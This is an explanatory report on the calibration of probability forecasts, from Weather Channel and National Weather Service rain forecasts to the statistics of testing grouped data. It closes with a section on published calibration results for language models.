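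Bickel and Kim asked Bruce Rose, a meteorologist and software designer at The Weather Channel, how the company made its forecasts. Computers supplied a first version, and human forecasters edited it for lead times of up to about six days. They changed the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probability itself. An algorithm then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description.

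The software counted any probability up to 29% as a dry forecast. Bickel and Kim suspect that it therefore treated 5% and 20% as nearly the same, which would also explain why The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts gave 10% only half as often as 20%. They present this explanation as likely, but they had no record of individual edits with which to test it.

### The missing 50%

At longer lead times, The Weather Channel oddly almost never forecast a 50% chance of rain. Eight days ahead, it forecast a 50% chance 95 times and a 60% chance 4,082 times. Another 3,395 of the eight-day forecasts were 0%, so forecasts of 0% and 60% together made up 44% of the total.

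The forecasts made nine days ahead were too confident. Their stated probabilities ranged from 0% to 60%, but the observed frequencies ranged only from 12% to 32%. Calibrated forecasts would have stayed within that narrower range. The skill score was −12% at eight days and −8% at nine, so always forecasting the base rate would have scored better.

Human forecasters rarely edited anything beyond six days, so these figures show what the computers produced unaided. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) report that the gap at 50% was intentional, because The Weather Channel believed people would read a 50% forecast as an admission that it didn't know. The researchers object that 50% is more than twice the base rate, so it is a strong statement that rain is likely.

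The two problems therefore have different causes in the same procedure. Editing probably distorted the low probabilities at short leads, while the machine's extreme probabilities remained at long leads because nobody edited them. A single diagram of all 169,163 forecasts would have mixed the two problems together.

### Warm and cool seasons

Bickel and Kim also split each lead time into a cool season (October to March) and a warm one (April to September). In this table, the error is the average forecast minus the observed frequency, in percentage points, so a positive number means over-forecasting.

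| Lead time | Error, cool | Error, warm | Skill, cool | Skill, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | +2.9 | +8.6 | 44.3% | 22.5% |
| 1 day | +1.4 | +6.4 | 39.2% | 19.4% |
| 3 days | +2.2 | +4.4 | 19.0% | 11.2% |
| 6 days | +0.8 | +3.5 | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| 7 days | −2.7 | +0.4 | 0.7% | −0.2% |
| 8 days | +2.6 | +9.1 | −5.3% | −22.7% |
| 9 days | +2.7 | +1.2 | −9.8% | −5.9% |

Same-day rain was slightly less common in the warm season than in the cool season, but The Weather Channel gave it a higher average probability (26% versus 21%). The over-forecasting came mainly from probabilities below 50%. At the shortest leads, skill in the warm season was also about half that in the cool season, mostly because the warm-season forecasts had less resolution.

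The pooled same-day error of 5.2 points depends partly on which months the study covered. Its 14 months included two Novembers and two Decembers but only one summer, so 60% of the cases came from the cool season. If the two seasons were weighted equally, the average error would be almost 5.8 points.

The data also cover only one summer, so they can't show whether The Weather Channel always over-forecast summer rain or whether 2005 was unusual.

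### Thirteen million forecasts

For the second study, Bickel and colleagues chose 734 weather stations, then looked for a zip code centered within 10 km of each. They collected forecasts for exactly two years, from November 2008 to October 2010, so that the seasons had nearly equal weight. They ended up with 12,805,373 forecast-observation pairs. The National Weather Service supplied forecasts for one to three days ahead, The Weather Channel for one to nine, and CustomWeather, a San Francisco company, for one to fourteen.

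The three providers forecast slightly different events. CustomWeather's probabilities covered 24 hours and the others' covered 12, so it rained in about 31% of CustomWeather's periods and 22% of the others'. The Weather Channel's period ran from 7 am to 7 pm local time everywhere. The Weather Service used one fixed period for the whole country, which in winter ran from 7 am to 7 pm in the East and from 4 am to 4 pm on the Pacific coast.

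These are the average errors for the two 12-hour providers, again in percentage points:

| Lead time | Weather Channel, cool | Weather Channel, warm | Weather Service, cool | Weather Service, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | +3.2 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.0 |
| 2 days | +1.5 | −0.2 | −3.1 | −4.5 |
| 3 days | −2.0 | −2.6 | −5.0 | −6.0 |
| 4 days | −2.4 | −2.9 | | |
| 5 days | −2.8 | −2.9 | | |
| 6 days | −3.4 | −3.1 | | |
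| 7 days | −5.0 | −4.3 | | |
| 8 days | +2.3 | +2.8 | | |
| 9 days | +1.6 | +2.2 | | |
| All leads | −0.8 | −1.2 | −3.2 | −4.5 |

The Weather Channel's pooled cool-season error was only −0.8 points because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. Its forecasts were 3.2 points too high at one day ahead, 5.0 points too low at seven and 2.3 points too high at eight. The errors at the nine lead times average 2.7 points when their signs are ignored, more than three times the pooled figure. The pooled error also depends on which lead times are included. If The Weather Channel had stopped at seven days, its pooled error would have been −1.6 points, twice as large, even though some of its worst forecasts were for eight and nine days ahead.

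The average forecast rose from 16.6% at seven days ahead to 23.9% at eight. The weather does not explain this jump, since it rained 22% of the time at every lead. In the warm season, The Weather Channel's most common eight-day forecast was 60%, which it gave on more than a fifth of the days that stayed dry.

The Weather Service's errors all have the same sign, so they can't cancel, but the pooled figure still doesn't show how they change with lead time. The average cool-season forecast fell from 20.1% one day ahead to 16.8% three days ahead, while the frequency of rain stayed at about 22%. Moving each probability towards the base rate at longer leads would have left the average roughly unchanged.

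Some of this shortfall may come from the website rather than the forecasters. The Weather Service didn't display a 0% chance of rain, and it usually didn't display 10% either, so Bickel and colleagues counted a missing probability as 0%. If half of all forecasts were blank and the forecasters had meant 10% by every blank, this would lower the average forecast by 5 points, as much as the whole cool-season error at three days. The researchers argue that most users would take a blank to mean no chance of rain. That makes this a fair check of the forecasts as the public saw them, though the forecasters may have believed something different.

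Two years earlier, in a conference abstract with nearly the same title, *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, the researchers had described the Weather Service's forecasts as well calibrated, but also as 6 points too low on average three days ahead. These descriptions can't both be true under the definition used here, because calibrated forecasts match the base rate on average. In the full paper, they concluded that most of the Weather Service's stated probabilities were not well calibrated. They based this on the same 99% band as in the first study, and acknowledged that it is too narrow because the forecasts are not independent, but didn't estimate by how much.

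At the three lead times that both forecasters covered, The Weather Channel had the smaller average error in five of six comparisons, but the Weather Service had the higher skill score in all six. For one-day forecasts in the cool season, for example, the Weather Service scored 46.9% and The Weather Channel scored 42.0%. The Weather Service scored higher because its forecasts had better resolution, which affected the score far more than calibration did.

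CustomWeather's largest error was in its one-day warm-season forecasts, which were 6.4 points too low, although one-day forecasts should be the easiest to get right. Its two-day forecasts for the same season were only 1.5 points too low. Its skill was negative for forecasts seven or more days ahead. The company's founder told the researchers that its data for those lead times contained no usable probabilities, so the company had to derive them from predicted rainfall totals.

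### When 60% meant less than 50%

Pooling the lead times also distorted the curve. *What's the chance of rain?*, a set of regional tables based on the same data, shows how often it rained after each of The Weather Channel's stated probabilities. In the Southeast in the warm season, with all lead times pooled, it rained after 55% of the 50% forecasts but only 42% of the 60% forecasts, and after 84% of the 70% forecasts.

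The one-day forecasts show no such dip. Forecasts of 50%, 60% and 70% came true 57%, 67% and 86% of the time. Nine days ahead, forecasts of 50% and 60% came true 30% and 36% of the time, and there were hardly any 70% forecasts. The dip appears in the pooled data because The Weather Channel used 60% mostly at long leads, where it came true much less often, and used 50% and 70% mostly at short ones. Roughly three quarters of the 60% forecasts must have been for seven to nine days ahead to produce the pooled figure of 42%. The tables for six other regions show the same dip in both seasons.

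Errors can still cancel out within a single lead time. The eight-day warm-season forecasts were only 2.8 points too high on average across the country. In the Southeast, however, it rained after 15% of the eight-day 0% forecasts and after only 38% of the 60% forecasts. Errors of 15 and 22 points in opposite directions largely cancel in an average, so each lead time needs a reliability diagram as well as a mean error.

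### One forecast in seven regions

The next table covers seven of the nine climate regions in the warm season. The base rates are calculated from the variances that Bickel and colleagues report, and each of the other columns shows how often it rained after a particular Weather Channel forecast.

| Region | Base rate | 1 day ahead, "20%" | 9 days ahead, "20%" | 9 days ahead, "0%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
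| West | 5% | 7% | 11% | 2% |
| Southwest | 16% | 11% | 17% | 10% |
| South | 20% | 11% | 18% | 15% |
| East North Central | 24% | 11% | 24% | 20% |
| Southeast | 28% | 12% | 26% | 17% |
| Northeast | 27% | 11% | 27% | 19% |
| Central | 26% | 12% | 28% | 19% |

One day ahead, a 20% forecast was too high in every region by a similar amount, so a single national correction would have worked fairly well. Nine days ahead, a 20% forecast was too high in the West, where it rained 11% of the time, and too low in the Southeast, where it rained 26% of the time. The average across the seven regions, weighted equally, is 22%, so a national diagram with that weighting would have placed the nine-day 20% forecast close to the diagonal. The tables don't give the number of 20% forecasts in each region, so the true national figure could differ a little.

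The base rates explain most of the pattern. In six of the seven regions, the frequency of rain after a 20% forecast made nine days ahead was within about two percentage points of the region's usual frequency, so someone in Ohio or Georgia learned almost nothing from that forecast. The exception was the West (here, California and Nevada), where summer rain is so rare that a 20% forecast was followed by rain about twice as often as usual.

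In the group of states around Minnesota and Iowa, the chance of rain forecast nine days ahead had little relation to how often it rained. After forecasts of 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%, it rained 20%, 25%, 24% and 23% of the time. In the West, it rained 2%, 7%, 11% and 18% of the time after the same four forecasts. The western forecasts put the days in the right order but gave the wrong percentages, which can be fixed by replacing each percentage with the observed frequency. That fix could not have done much for the forecasts around Minnesota and Iowa.

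### Was pooling a problem?

Bickel and colleagues divided the country into climate regions and the year into seasons to pool cases with similar base rates. They cited Hamill and Juras's warning that a conclusion drawn from pooled data can fail within groups, but wrote that this was "not a significant issue in our case".

As evidence, they report that the Weather Service had a higher skill score than The Weather Channel in all but three of 54 comparisons (nine regions, three lead times and two seasons). The three exceptions they list are the West at one and two days in the cool season, and East North Central at three days in the warm season. Their table shows a fourth, the West at three days in the cool season, where The Weather Channel scored 0.351 and the Weather Service 0.318.

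Even so, 50 out of 54 is strong support for the national ranking. The fourth case matters because it means The Weather Channel was ahead at every lead time in the cool season in California and Nevada. It also had to forecast about three hours further ahead there, because its 12-hour period started later. The different periods make the comparison imperfect, but the national ranking would have misled a Californian choosing a winter forecast.

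The pooled skill scores hold up too. On Hamill and Juras's islands, pooling made worthless forecasts look skillful. Here the Weather Service's pooled one-day scores were 46.9% in the cool season and 35.8% in the warm one, and the plain averages of the nine regional scores are 43.9% and 34.2%. That is some inflation, but not enough to change anyone's opinion of the forecasts. (An average weighted by the number of forecasts in each region would be slightly different.)

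Some of the paper's other conclusions hold up less well when checked group by group. The researchers report that The Weather Channel's forecasts had positive skill from one to seven days ahead. At seven days in the warm season, the pooled skill score was 3.8%, but the scores were negative in the Northeast and two northern regions, and zero in the Central region. The West scored 15.9%, far above any other region.

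The claim is wrong for calibration. Pooling the lead times shrank The Weather Channel's cool-season error to less than a point and made 60% look like a weaker forecast than 50%. Pooling the regions would have hidden opposite errors in the nine-day 20% forecasts. This doesn't contradict the researchers' main conclusion, because they were asking who forecast better and made the claim about pooling to defend their answer. But it would be a mistake to apply the claim to a different question, such as whether a viewer in Nevada could believe a 20% chance of rain.

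### How long the results lasted

These are historical results, and parts of the first study were out of date by the second. The Weather Channel's one-day forecasts were 6.4 points too high in the summer of 2005, but 0.6 points too high in the summers of 2009 and 2010. In the first study, 20% was also by far the company's most common forecast at three to six days, but Bickel and colleagues found relatively few 20% forecasts in the second.

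Skill had also improved, by more than the 2011 paper suggests. The paper compares its scores for one, two and three days ahead with scores from the first study that are really for the same day, one day and two days ahead, and so concludes that The Weather Channel's cool-season scores had fallen slightly. With the lead times matched correctly, the one-day score rose from 39.2% to 42.0% in the cool season and from 19.4% to 33.0% in the warm season. Some of the increase may not be real improvement, because the second study covered many more places and recorded the forecasts five and a half hours later in the day.

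Both services have since changed how they make forecasts. *Development of Precipitation Postprocessing at the Weather Company* (Hamill, Gaudet and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combines several computer models, corrects them statistically by comparing past forecasts with what happened, and derives each probability from the corrected ensemble. People step in only when they judge the result to be poor. The National Weather Service now relies on the National Blend of Models. *An Update on Recent Development with the National Blend of Models* (Levine, Rudack and colleagues, 2024) describes the blend as calibrated guidance that saves forecasters time. The blend normally gives more weight to models that have done well recently, but NOAA (2026) explained in a user webinar that experts set the weights for rain probabilities.

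Newer checks of these services exist, but the published summaries focus on which provider is most accurate, not on calibration. ForecastWatch's *Analysis of 2024 One-to-Five Day Out Forecasts* (2025) compared 15 providers worldwide on high and low temperatures, probability of precipitation and two other kinds of rain forecast. Microsoft had the highest overall accuracy, at 79.51%, followed by The Weather Channel at 79.23%. Microsoft also ranked first for probability of precipitation. ForecastWatch's *Global and Regional Weather Forecast Accuracy Overview 2021-2024* compares providers on 84 measures, with forecasts up to 14 days ahead.

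ForecastWatch's announcement of its 2024 results includes no reliability diagram and doesn't break down the rain probabilities by season or lead time. The ranking might help someone choose a weather app, but it can't show whether it now rains on 20% of the days when The Weather Channel forecasts a 20% chance. It also covers only forecasts up to five days ahead, and The Weather Channel's forecasts used to be most wrong at longer lead times.

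## How many forecasts each group needs

Dividing forecasts into groups can reveal errors that a pooled result hides, but it leaves fewer cases in each group. If a group is too small, an analyst can't tell a real calibration error from chance.

### Cases for one point

The 99% band around a point on the reliability diagram shows how many cases an analyst needs. It extends 2.576 × √(f(1 − f)/N) on either side of the stated probability f. Setting this equal to an error e and solving for N gives

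N = f(1 − f) × (2.576/e)²

For a 5-point error in forecasts of 30%, a group needs 0.21 × (2.576/0.05)², or about 560, independent cases. For the same error, it needs about 660 for forecasts of 50% and about 240 for forecasts of 10%.

Even 560 cases give only an even chance of catching the error. If it really rains after 35% of the 30% forecasts, the observed frequency is about as likely to fall just inside the edge of the band as just outside it. A 90% chance of catching the error takes more than twice as many cases:

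| True frequency after a 30% forecast | Cases for a 50% chance of detection | Cases for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 140 | 330 |
| 35% | 560 | 1,300 |
| 32% | 3,500 | 7,900 |

### Cases for 1,782 points

The second US rain study covered nine climate regions, two seasons and, for The Weather Channel, nine lead times. With 11 stated probabilities from 0% to 100%, that makes 9 × 2 × 9 × 11 = 1,782 cells, each with its own point on a diagram. At 560 cases per cell, checking every cell would need about a million independent forecasts, spread evenly across the cells.

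The 169,163 forecasts in Bickel and Kim's first study would have averaged 95 per cell. With that many, the band around a 30% forecast extends 12 points on either side. Forecasters use some probabilities much more than others, so the cells for rarely used ones, such as The Weather Channel's 50% at long lead times, would have had far fewer forecasts.

Checking many cells also produces false alarms. About 1% of calibrated points fall outside a 99% band, so about 18 of the 1,782 cells would fall outside by chance even if every forecast were calibrated. (The number is nearer 15 if 0% and 100% are meant literally, because a calibrated 0% forecast can never be followed by rain.) If an analyst finds 60 cells outside their bands, up to about 18 may be false alarms, and the diagrams don't show which. With 69 independent cells, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 50%.

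### Neighboring days and stations

These figures assume independent cases, but weather forecasts tend to go wrong together. A front that arrives a day early can bring rain to every town in a region when all their forecasts gave a low chance of it. An area of high pressure that stays longer than expected can make forecasts wrong for several days in a row.

What matters for calibration is the correlation between forecast errors, x − f. If every pair of errors among N cases has correlation r, those cases are worth only

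N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones for estimating the average error. Atger (2004), in *Relative impact of model quality and ensemble deficiencies*, used forecasts for 48 grid points over Europe on 351 winter days. For the purposes of an idealized study, he treated these 16,848 cases as independent. Suppose instead that errors at different points on the same day had a correlation of 0.2. Each day would then be worth 48/10.4, or 4.6, independent cases, and the whole set about 1,600. Adding more grid points would hardly help, because the formula never gives more than 1/r per day, which is 5 here.

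Dependence between days is limited if the forecaster uses all the available information. A forecaster issuing a one-day forecast for Wednesday already knows Tuesday's weather. If Tuesday's error helped predict Wednesday's, the forecaster would have allowed for it, so the errors are uncorrelated from day to day. But a forecaster issuing a five-day forecast on Monday for Saturday doesn't yet know the weather from Tuesday to Friday. One unexpected change during the week can therefore cause errors in several five-day forecasts.

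When forecasts are daily and the lead time is T days, only errors less than T days apart can be correlated. In *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence*, Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue (2020) therefore divide the number of forecasts by T to get a rough effective sample size, which they call very pessimistic. Atger's example used four-day forecasts, so the 1,600 cases could shrink further, to about 400. By the same estimate, checking nine-day forecasts could take nine times as many days as checking one-day forecasts.

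This limit does not apply to a forecaster who ignores recent weather. Someone who forecasts the base rate every day will understate the chance of rain throughout a wet spell, whatever the lead time.

Block resampling can allow for both kinds of dependence without assuming an ideal forecaster. The analyst cuts the record into blocks of, say, ten consecutive days, keeping all the stations' forecasts and observations for those days together. A computer then draws blocks at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as in the original record, and recalculates the gap between stated probability and observed frequency. The spread of the gaps over a thousand repetitions shows how uncertain the original gap was. Errors shared within a block stay together, so they widen the spread. The consistency bars described earlier don't allow for shared errors, because they simulate each outcome separately.

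The blocks have to be longer than the typical run of related errors, but there must also be enough of them. Two years contain only 73 ten-day blocks, or about 36 per season. If errors are related across a whole year, as in Wilks's long-range outlooks, each block has to be at least a year long, and two years of data provide at most two blocks, which is far too few.

### Testing all the groups together

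Testing all the groups together avoids the problem of running hundreds of separate tests. *Testing the reliability of forecasting systems* (Bröcker, 2021) describes such a test for several kinds of forecast. For a yes-or-no event, the analyst divides each forecast's error by the standard deviation expected if the forecast is calibrated, giving (x − f)/√(f(1 − f)), where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For one-day forecasts, the analyst adds up these values within each group, squares the total, divides by the number of cases in the group, and sums the results over the groups. If the forecasts are calibrated, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per group.

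The forecaster in the first section gave a 30% chance of rain on 150 winter days, of which 60 were wet, and on 150 summer days, of which 30 were wet. Calibrated forecasts would lead to about 45 wet days in each season. If these were one-day forecasts, winter and summer each contribute 15²/(150 × 0.21) = 7.14 to the sum, for a total of 14.3. The p-value (the chance of a sum at least this large if the forecasts are calibrated) is about 0.0008. The same test on all 300 days together gives a sum of zero, because the forecasts implied 90 wet days and there were 90.

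At longer lead times, the test also has to allow for correlated errors. Bröcker estimates the correlations from pairs of errors less than T steps apart in the data and adjusts the sum for them. He tried the test with and without this adjustment on calibrated forecasts of an invented rainfall climate, made four months ahead. Over 1,000 repetitions, the unadjusted test rejected these forecasts too often, while the adjusted test behaved correctly.

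Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue applied a similar test to ECMWF's five-day temperature forecasts at six European weather stations over four winters, about 360 days per station. They used rank histograms, which should be flat for a calibrated ensemble. With 50 ensemble members and three groups, there are 153 bars in total and more than 11,000 correlations to estimate, which is hopeless with 360 days. They therefore summarized each histogram by two numbers, one for tilt and one for a U shape, which left 21 variances and covariances. These are the p-values:

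| Station | Groups | All cases together | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salla, Finland | Temperature | 0.011 | 0.0007 |
| Sankt Peter-Ording, Germany | Temperature | 0.070 | 0.11 |
| Cork, Ireland | Temperature | 0.00001 | 0.0005 |
| Beauvais, France | Temperature | 0.23 | 0.011 |
| Slatina, Romania | Wind | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |
| Monte Real, Portugal | Wind | 0.0005 | 0.0057 |

The forecasts for Beauvais pass the pooled test comfortably but do badly on the grouped one. The histograms suggest that they were too low in warm conditions and too high in cold ones. At Slatina, the pooled histogram made the ensemble look too narrow. But the grouped histograms show that the forecasts were too cold when the wind was light and slightly too warm otherwise, so widening the ensemble would have been the wrong remedy.

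The temperature groups are based on the average of 51 values, the 50 ensemble members and the observation. If the ensemble is calibrated, the histograms should still be flat, even though these groups seem to break the rule that a group must be known in advance. In a calibrated ensemble, the observation is interchangeable with any member, so the average doesn't help identify which value is the observation.

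Grouping can also weaken a test. At four of the six stations, the grouped p-value was higher than the pooled one, because the grouped test estimates more quantities from the same data. Bröcker found a larger difference in two years of forecasts for a station near Bremen, Germany, where the p-value was 0.17 for all cases together and 0.58 with the cases split into three groups. He suggests there may be a calibration problem but too little data for the grouped test to detect it. The evidence for a problem is weak, though, since calibrated forecasts would give a p-value of 0.17 or lower about one time in six.

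### Finding the groups that failed

To fix a problem, a forecaster has to know which group is miscalibrated, and a joint test can show only that at least one group is. The simplest protection against false alarms when testing each group is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 1% across 1,782 cells, each cell's test must use a significance level of 0.0000056. The band then extends 4.5 standard deviations instead of 2.576, and the number of cases needed to detect a 5-point error in 30% forecasts rises from 560 to about 1,700.

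False discovery rate control is less strict. It allows some false alarms but limits the average share of flagged groups that are false alarms. In the usual version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the analyst sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the first with q/m, the second with 2q/m and so on, where m is the number of tests and q is the acceptable share of false alarms. The analyst then finds the last p-value at or below its threshold and flags that group and every group before it.

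For the six grouped p-values in the table, the Bonferroni threshold at the 5% level is 0.05/6, or 0.0083, which flags Slatina, Cork, Salla and Monte Real but not Beauvais. The false discovery threshold with q = 5% also flags Beauvais, because for the fifth-lowest p-value it is 5 × 0.05/6, or 0.042. Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue tried both groupings at every station, so m should be 12. The threshold for Beauvais is then at least 0.021, which still flags it.

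The standard procedure is valid for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. A version that works under any dependence divides the thresholds by about eight for 1,782 tests. Neither version corrects p-values that ignore dependence between the cases, so the analyst has to account for that dependence first. Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue think it is hard even to pose properly the question of which group at a station caused a failure, because the groups' results depend on one another.

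### Sorting regions into five classes

When data are scarce, an analyst can also estimate fewer quantities per group. In *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts*, Weisheimer and Palmer (2014) replaced the points on each reliability diagram with the slope of one line. They wanted to answer a question from a UK government report about how good seasonal forecasts are on a scale of 1 to 5.

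Weisheimer and Palmer used forecasts from ECMWF's System 4, a 51-member ensemble, rerun for every year from 1981 to 2010. Forecasts started on 1 May covered June to August, and those started on 1 November covered December to February. For each of 21 land regions, they checked the stated chances of a cold, warm, dry or wet season, where each event meant the lowest or highest third of the usual range. With 21 regions, two seasons and four events, there were 168 diagrams.

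On each diagram, they fitted a line that gave more weight to probabilities the system used more often. They then resampled the forecasts 1,000 times, refitted the line each time, and took the range containing 75% of the slopes as its uncertainty. The classes depend on this range:

| Class | Description | Range of slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Perfect | Includes 1 and stays in the area of positive skill (above 0.5) |
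| 4 | Still very useful | At least 0.5 throughout, but excludes 1 |
| 3 | Marginally useful | Above zero, but does not qualify for class 4 or 5 |
| 2 | Not useful | Includes zero |
| 1 | Dangerously useless | Below zero |

Temperature forecasts did fairly well. Class 4 was the most common, none of the 84 diagrams fell into class 1, and only one, for cold winters in northern Asia, fell into class 2. Rainfall forecasts did worse, with class 3 the most common, followed, perhaps surprisingly, by class 5. Forecasts of dry summers were in class 2 for southern Europe and class 1 for northern Europe, where dry summers happened less often when the forecasts gave them a higher chance.

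Including the uncertainty stops an analyst from treating an estimated slope of 0.9 as a fault when the data are also consistent with a slope of 1. But the class then depends on the amount of data as well as on the forecasts, so with enough data, a region whose true slope is 0.9 would move from class 5 to class 4 without any change in its forecasts.

A 75% range is also narrow enough that it should miss the true slope about a quarter of the time, or on about 42 of the 168 diagrams. If a region's true slope were zero, it would land in class 1 about one time in eight by chance, so the label "dangerously useless" for a single region and season is less certain than it sounds. The ranges may also be too narrow even for 75% ranges, because each region has only 30 summers and 30 winters, however many grid points it contains. Weisheimer and Palmer describe their resampling as random draws from the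 set of forecasts, which would understate the uncertainty unless the draws kept each year's grid points together.

The classes also don't measure average bias. Weisheimer and Palmer defined "warm" separately for the model and for the real climate, so each event has a base rate of one third in both, and any constant error disappears. Forecasts for a region in class 5 could still be 2°C too warm before this adjustment.

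### Variation from winter to winter

In *Spatial and Interannual Variability of the Reliability of Ensemble-Based Probabilistic Forecasts*, Atger (2003) checked ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km above sea level over four consecutive winters and found that calibration varied widely by place and year. He concluded that calibration has to be checked separately for each place and winter, because pooling the data makes the forecasts look better than they are. But dividing the data makes the samples too small, which makes the forecasts look worse than they are, so he recommended a compromise.

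The second effect is easy to calculate for the reliability term of the Brier score. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, chance adds an average of f(1 − f)/N for each stated probability f, where N is the total number of cases in the group. For the 11 probabilities from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, these terms add up to 1.65/N, which is a negligible 0.0002 or so for 10,000 cases. If an analyst splits those cases into 100 equal groups, the total is 0.0165 in each group. That is nearly as large as the reliability term of 0.019 for this report's invented over-forecaster, whose probabilities were 10 to 20 points too high.

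Much of the difference in calibration between winters came from changes in the model's average bias. Once Atger had corrected the bias, calibration was almost constant over the four winters, even though ECMWF made two major changes to the ensemble in that time. Bias was also the main cause of poor calibration in his 2004 simulations. Local differences in bias explained much of the variation between places too, but only when he looked at each winter separately. One likely reason is that forecasts for a place can be too warm one winter and too cold the next, so the errors cancel over four years.

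Local bias is hard to correct because it can change from one winter to the next. A correction fitted to last winter's bias may be wrong this winter, and one fitted to several winters may average the bias away. Atger thought local corrections were unlikely to improve calibration much in practice because the samples were limited, and that correcting both the bias and the probabilities over the whole area might work better. Any correction must also be tested on separate cases, which leaves even fewer for fitting it.

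### One correction or many

The choice between local and global correction depends on how much the groups' true frequencies differ. Suppose that after 30% forecasts, the true frequency of rain varies between towns with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single correction for all the towns leaves a typical error of 5 points in each, however much data there is. A local correction based on n independent cases has a typical sampling error of √(0.21/n). The two errors are equal when n is 0.21/0.05², or 84, so the global correction is typically more accurate for a town with fewer cases.

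In the US rain data, this number differs between one-day and nine-day forecasts. The earlier table of warm-season forecasts covered seven of the nine climate regions, and in those it rained after 7% to 12% of The Weather Channel's one-day 20% forecasts. The same calculation then gives a break-even point of about 330 cases. For nine-day 20% forecasts, the range was 11% to 28%, and the break-even point is only about 40 cases.

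Partial pooling uses both sources of information. It takes a weighted average of the local and global frequencies, and the local one gets more weight as the number of local cases grows. For a town with n forecasts of 30% and rain after r of them, the estimate is

(84 × global frequency + r)/(84 + n)

This has the same form as Epstein's formula for trust in a forecaster, with 84 imaginary past cases in place of 10. If it rains after 35% of the 30% forecasts across all the towns, but after only 3 of 20 in one town, a local correction for that town would be 15% and the global one 35%. Partial pooling gives 31%. These are the typical errors of the three methods, in percentage points:

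| Local cases | Local correction | Global correction | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 84 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 560 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 1.8 |

The figure of 84 depends on how much the towns really differ, which the analyst has to estimate from how much more their results vary than chance would explain. If the cases are correlated, n should be the effective number of cases rather than the actual number.

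Forecasters can also add local information to a shared correction. In *Spatial Postprocessing of Ensemble Forecasts for Temperature Using Nonhomogeneous Gaussian Regression*, Feldmann, Scheuerer and Thorarinsdottir consider a statistical correction that includes the local climate as an input, so the same formula can give two towns different corrections.

Hindcasts can also supply more cases. Hagedorn, Hamill and Whitaker used them to correct ECMWF's temperature forecasts, with one start date a week over the autumns of 1982 to 2001, or about 280 in all. Forecasts a week apart are also less dependent on each other than daily ones. In *Using the ECMWF reforecast dataset to calibrate EPS forecasts*, Hagedorn tested corrections at 250 European stations using past forecasts from a window that moved with the date. A moving window lets the correction follow the seasons without dividing the year into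 fixed parts. But Weisheimer and Palmer caution that, for seasonal forecasts, even 30 years is too small a sample to assume that a correction will make future forecasts reliable.

Partial pooling works badly for a small group that is very different from the rest. In the earlier pooling example, the event followed 70% of all the 70% forecasts but none of those in one small group. If that group has 20 cases, the formula gives (84 × 70% + 0)/104, or 57%, for an event that did not happen in any of them. If the true frequency in the group were 70%, the chance of 20 misses in a row would be about 3 in 100 billion, so the misses are strong evidence that the group is different. An analyst should look at each group's own results before shrinking them towards the average.

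## What published language model calibration results say about their questions

When a paper claims that a language model is well calibrated, a verifier would want to know which version of the model the researchers tested, how they obtained its confidence, which questions they asked and how many, how they graded the answers, and whether they checked any groups separately. Most published results include most of this, and many include breakdowns by group. But the sentence summarizing the result often names the model without saying which questions it was tested on.

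### Early claims, 2022 to 2024

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested pretrained Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The models had learned to predict text but had not been trained to act as assistants. The questions were multiple choice with lettered options, and a model's confidence in an option was the probability it gave to that letter. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG-Bench, a collaborative collection of test tasks, and on four other question sets.

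"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reports good calibration on varied multiple-choice and true/false questions, but only "when they are provided in the right format". The format matters because calibration got worse when the models had to write out an answer instead of a letter, and when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely.

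Language model researchers have also checked calibration group by group. Kadavath and colleagues drew a separate calibration curve for each of the four other question sets, and they plotted the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on every BIG-Bench task against its accuracy on that task.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes models trained to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right, and their calibration did not always carry over to new kinds of questions. A 52-billion-parameter model trained on trivia questions made very well calibrated predictions for other trivia questions. On arithmetic, it was good at separating the problems it could solve from those it couldn't (ROC area 0.93), but its percentages were poor (Brier score 0.194). Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training cut that Brier score to 0.042. On a story-completion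 test, the trivia-trained model's Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. On math word problems, which were in neither training set, the trivia-trained model's predictions were mostly too low, while those of the model with more varied training were too high.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes a broader claim with less evidence. It describes the pretrained GPT-4 as "highly calibrated" without specifying in that sentence which questions were tested. The evidence is a plot for "a subset of the MMLU dataset", and the caption neither identifies the subset nor gives the number of questions. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so the choice of subset could affect the result considerably.

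A second plot in OpenAI's report shows that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made GPT-4's calibration much worse. The phrase "highly calibrated" therefore never described the GPT-4 that people used in ChatGPT. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds a similar pattern in three versions of a small model, Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a third, which had also been trained on preferences between answers.

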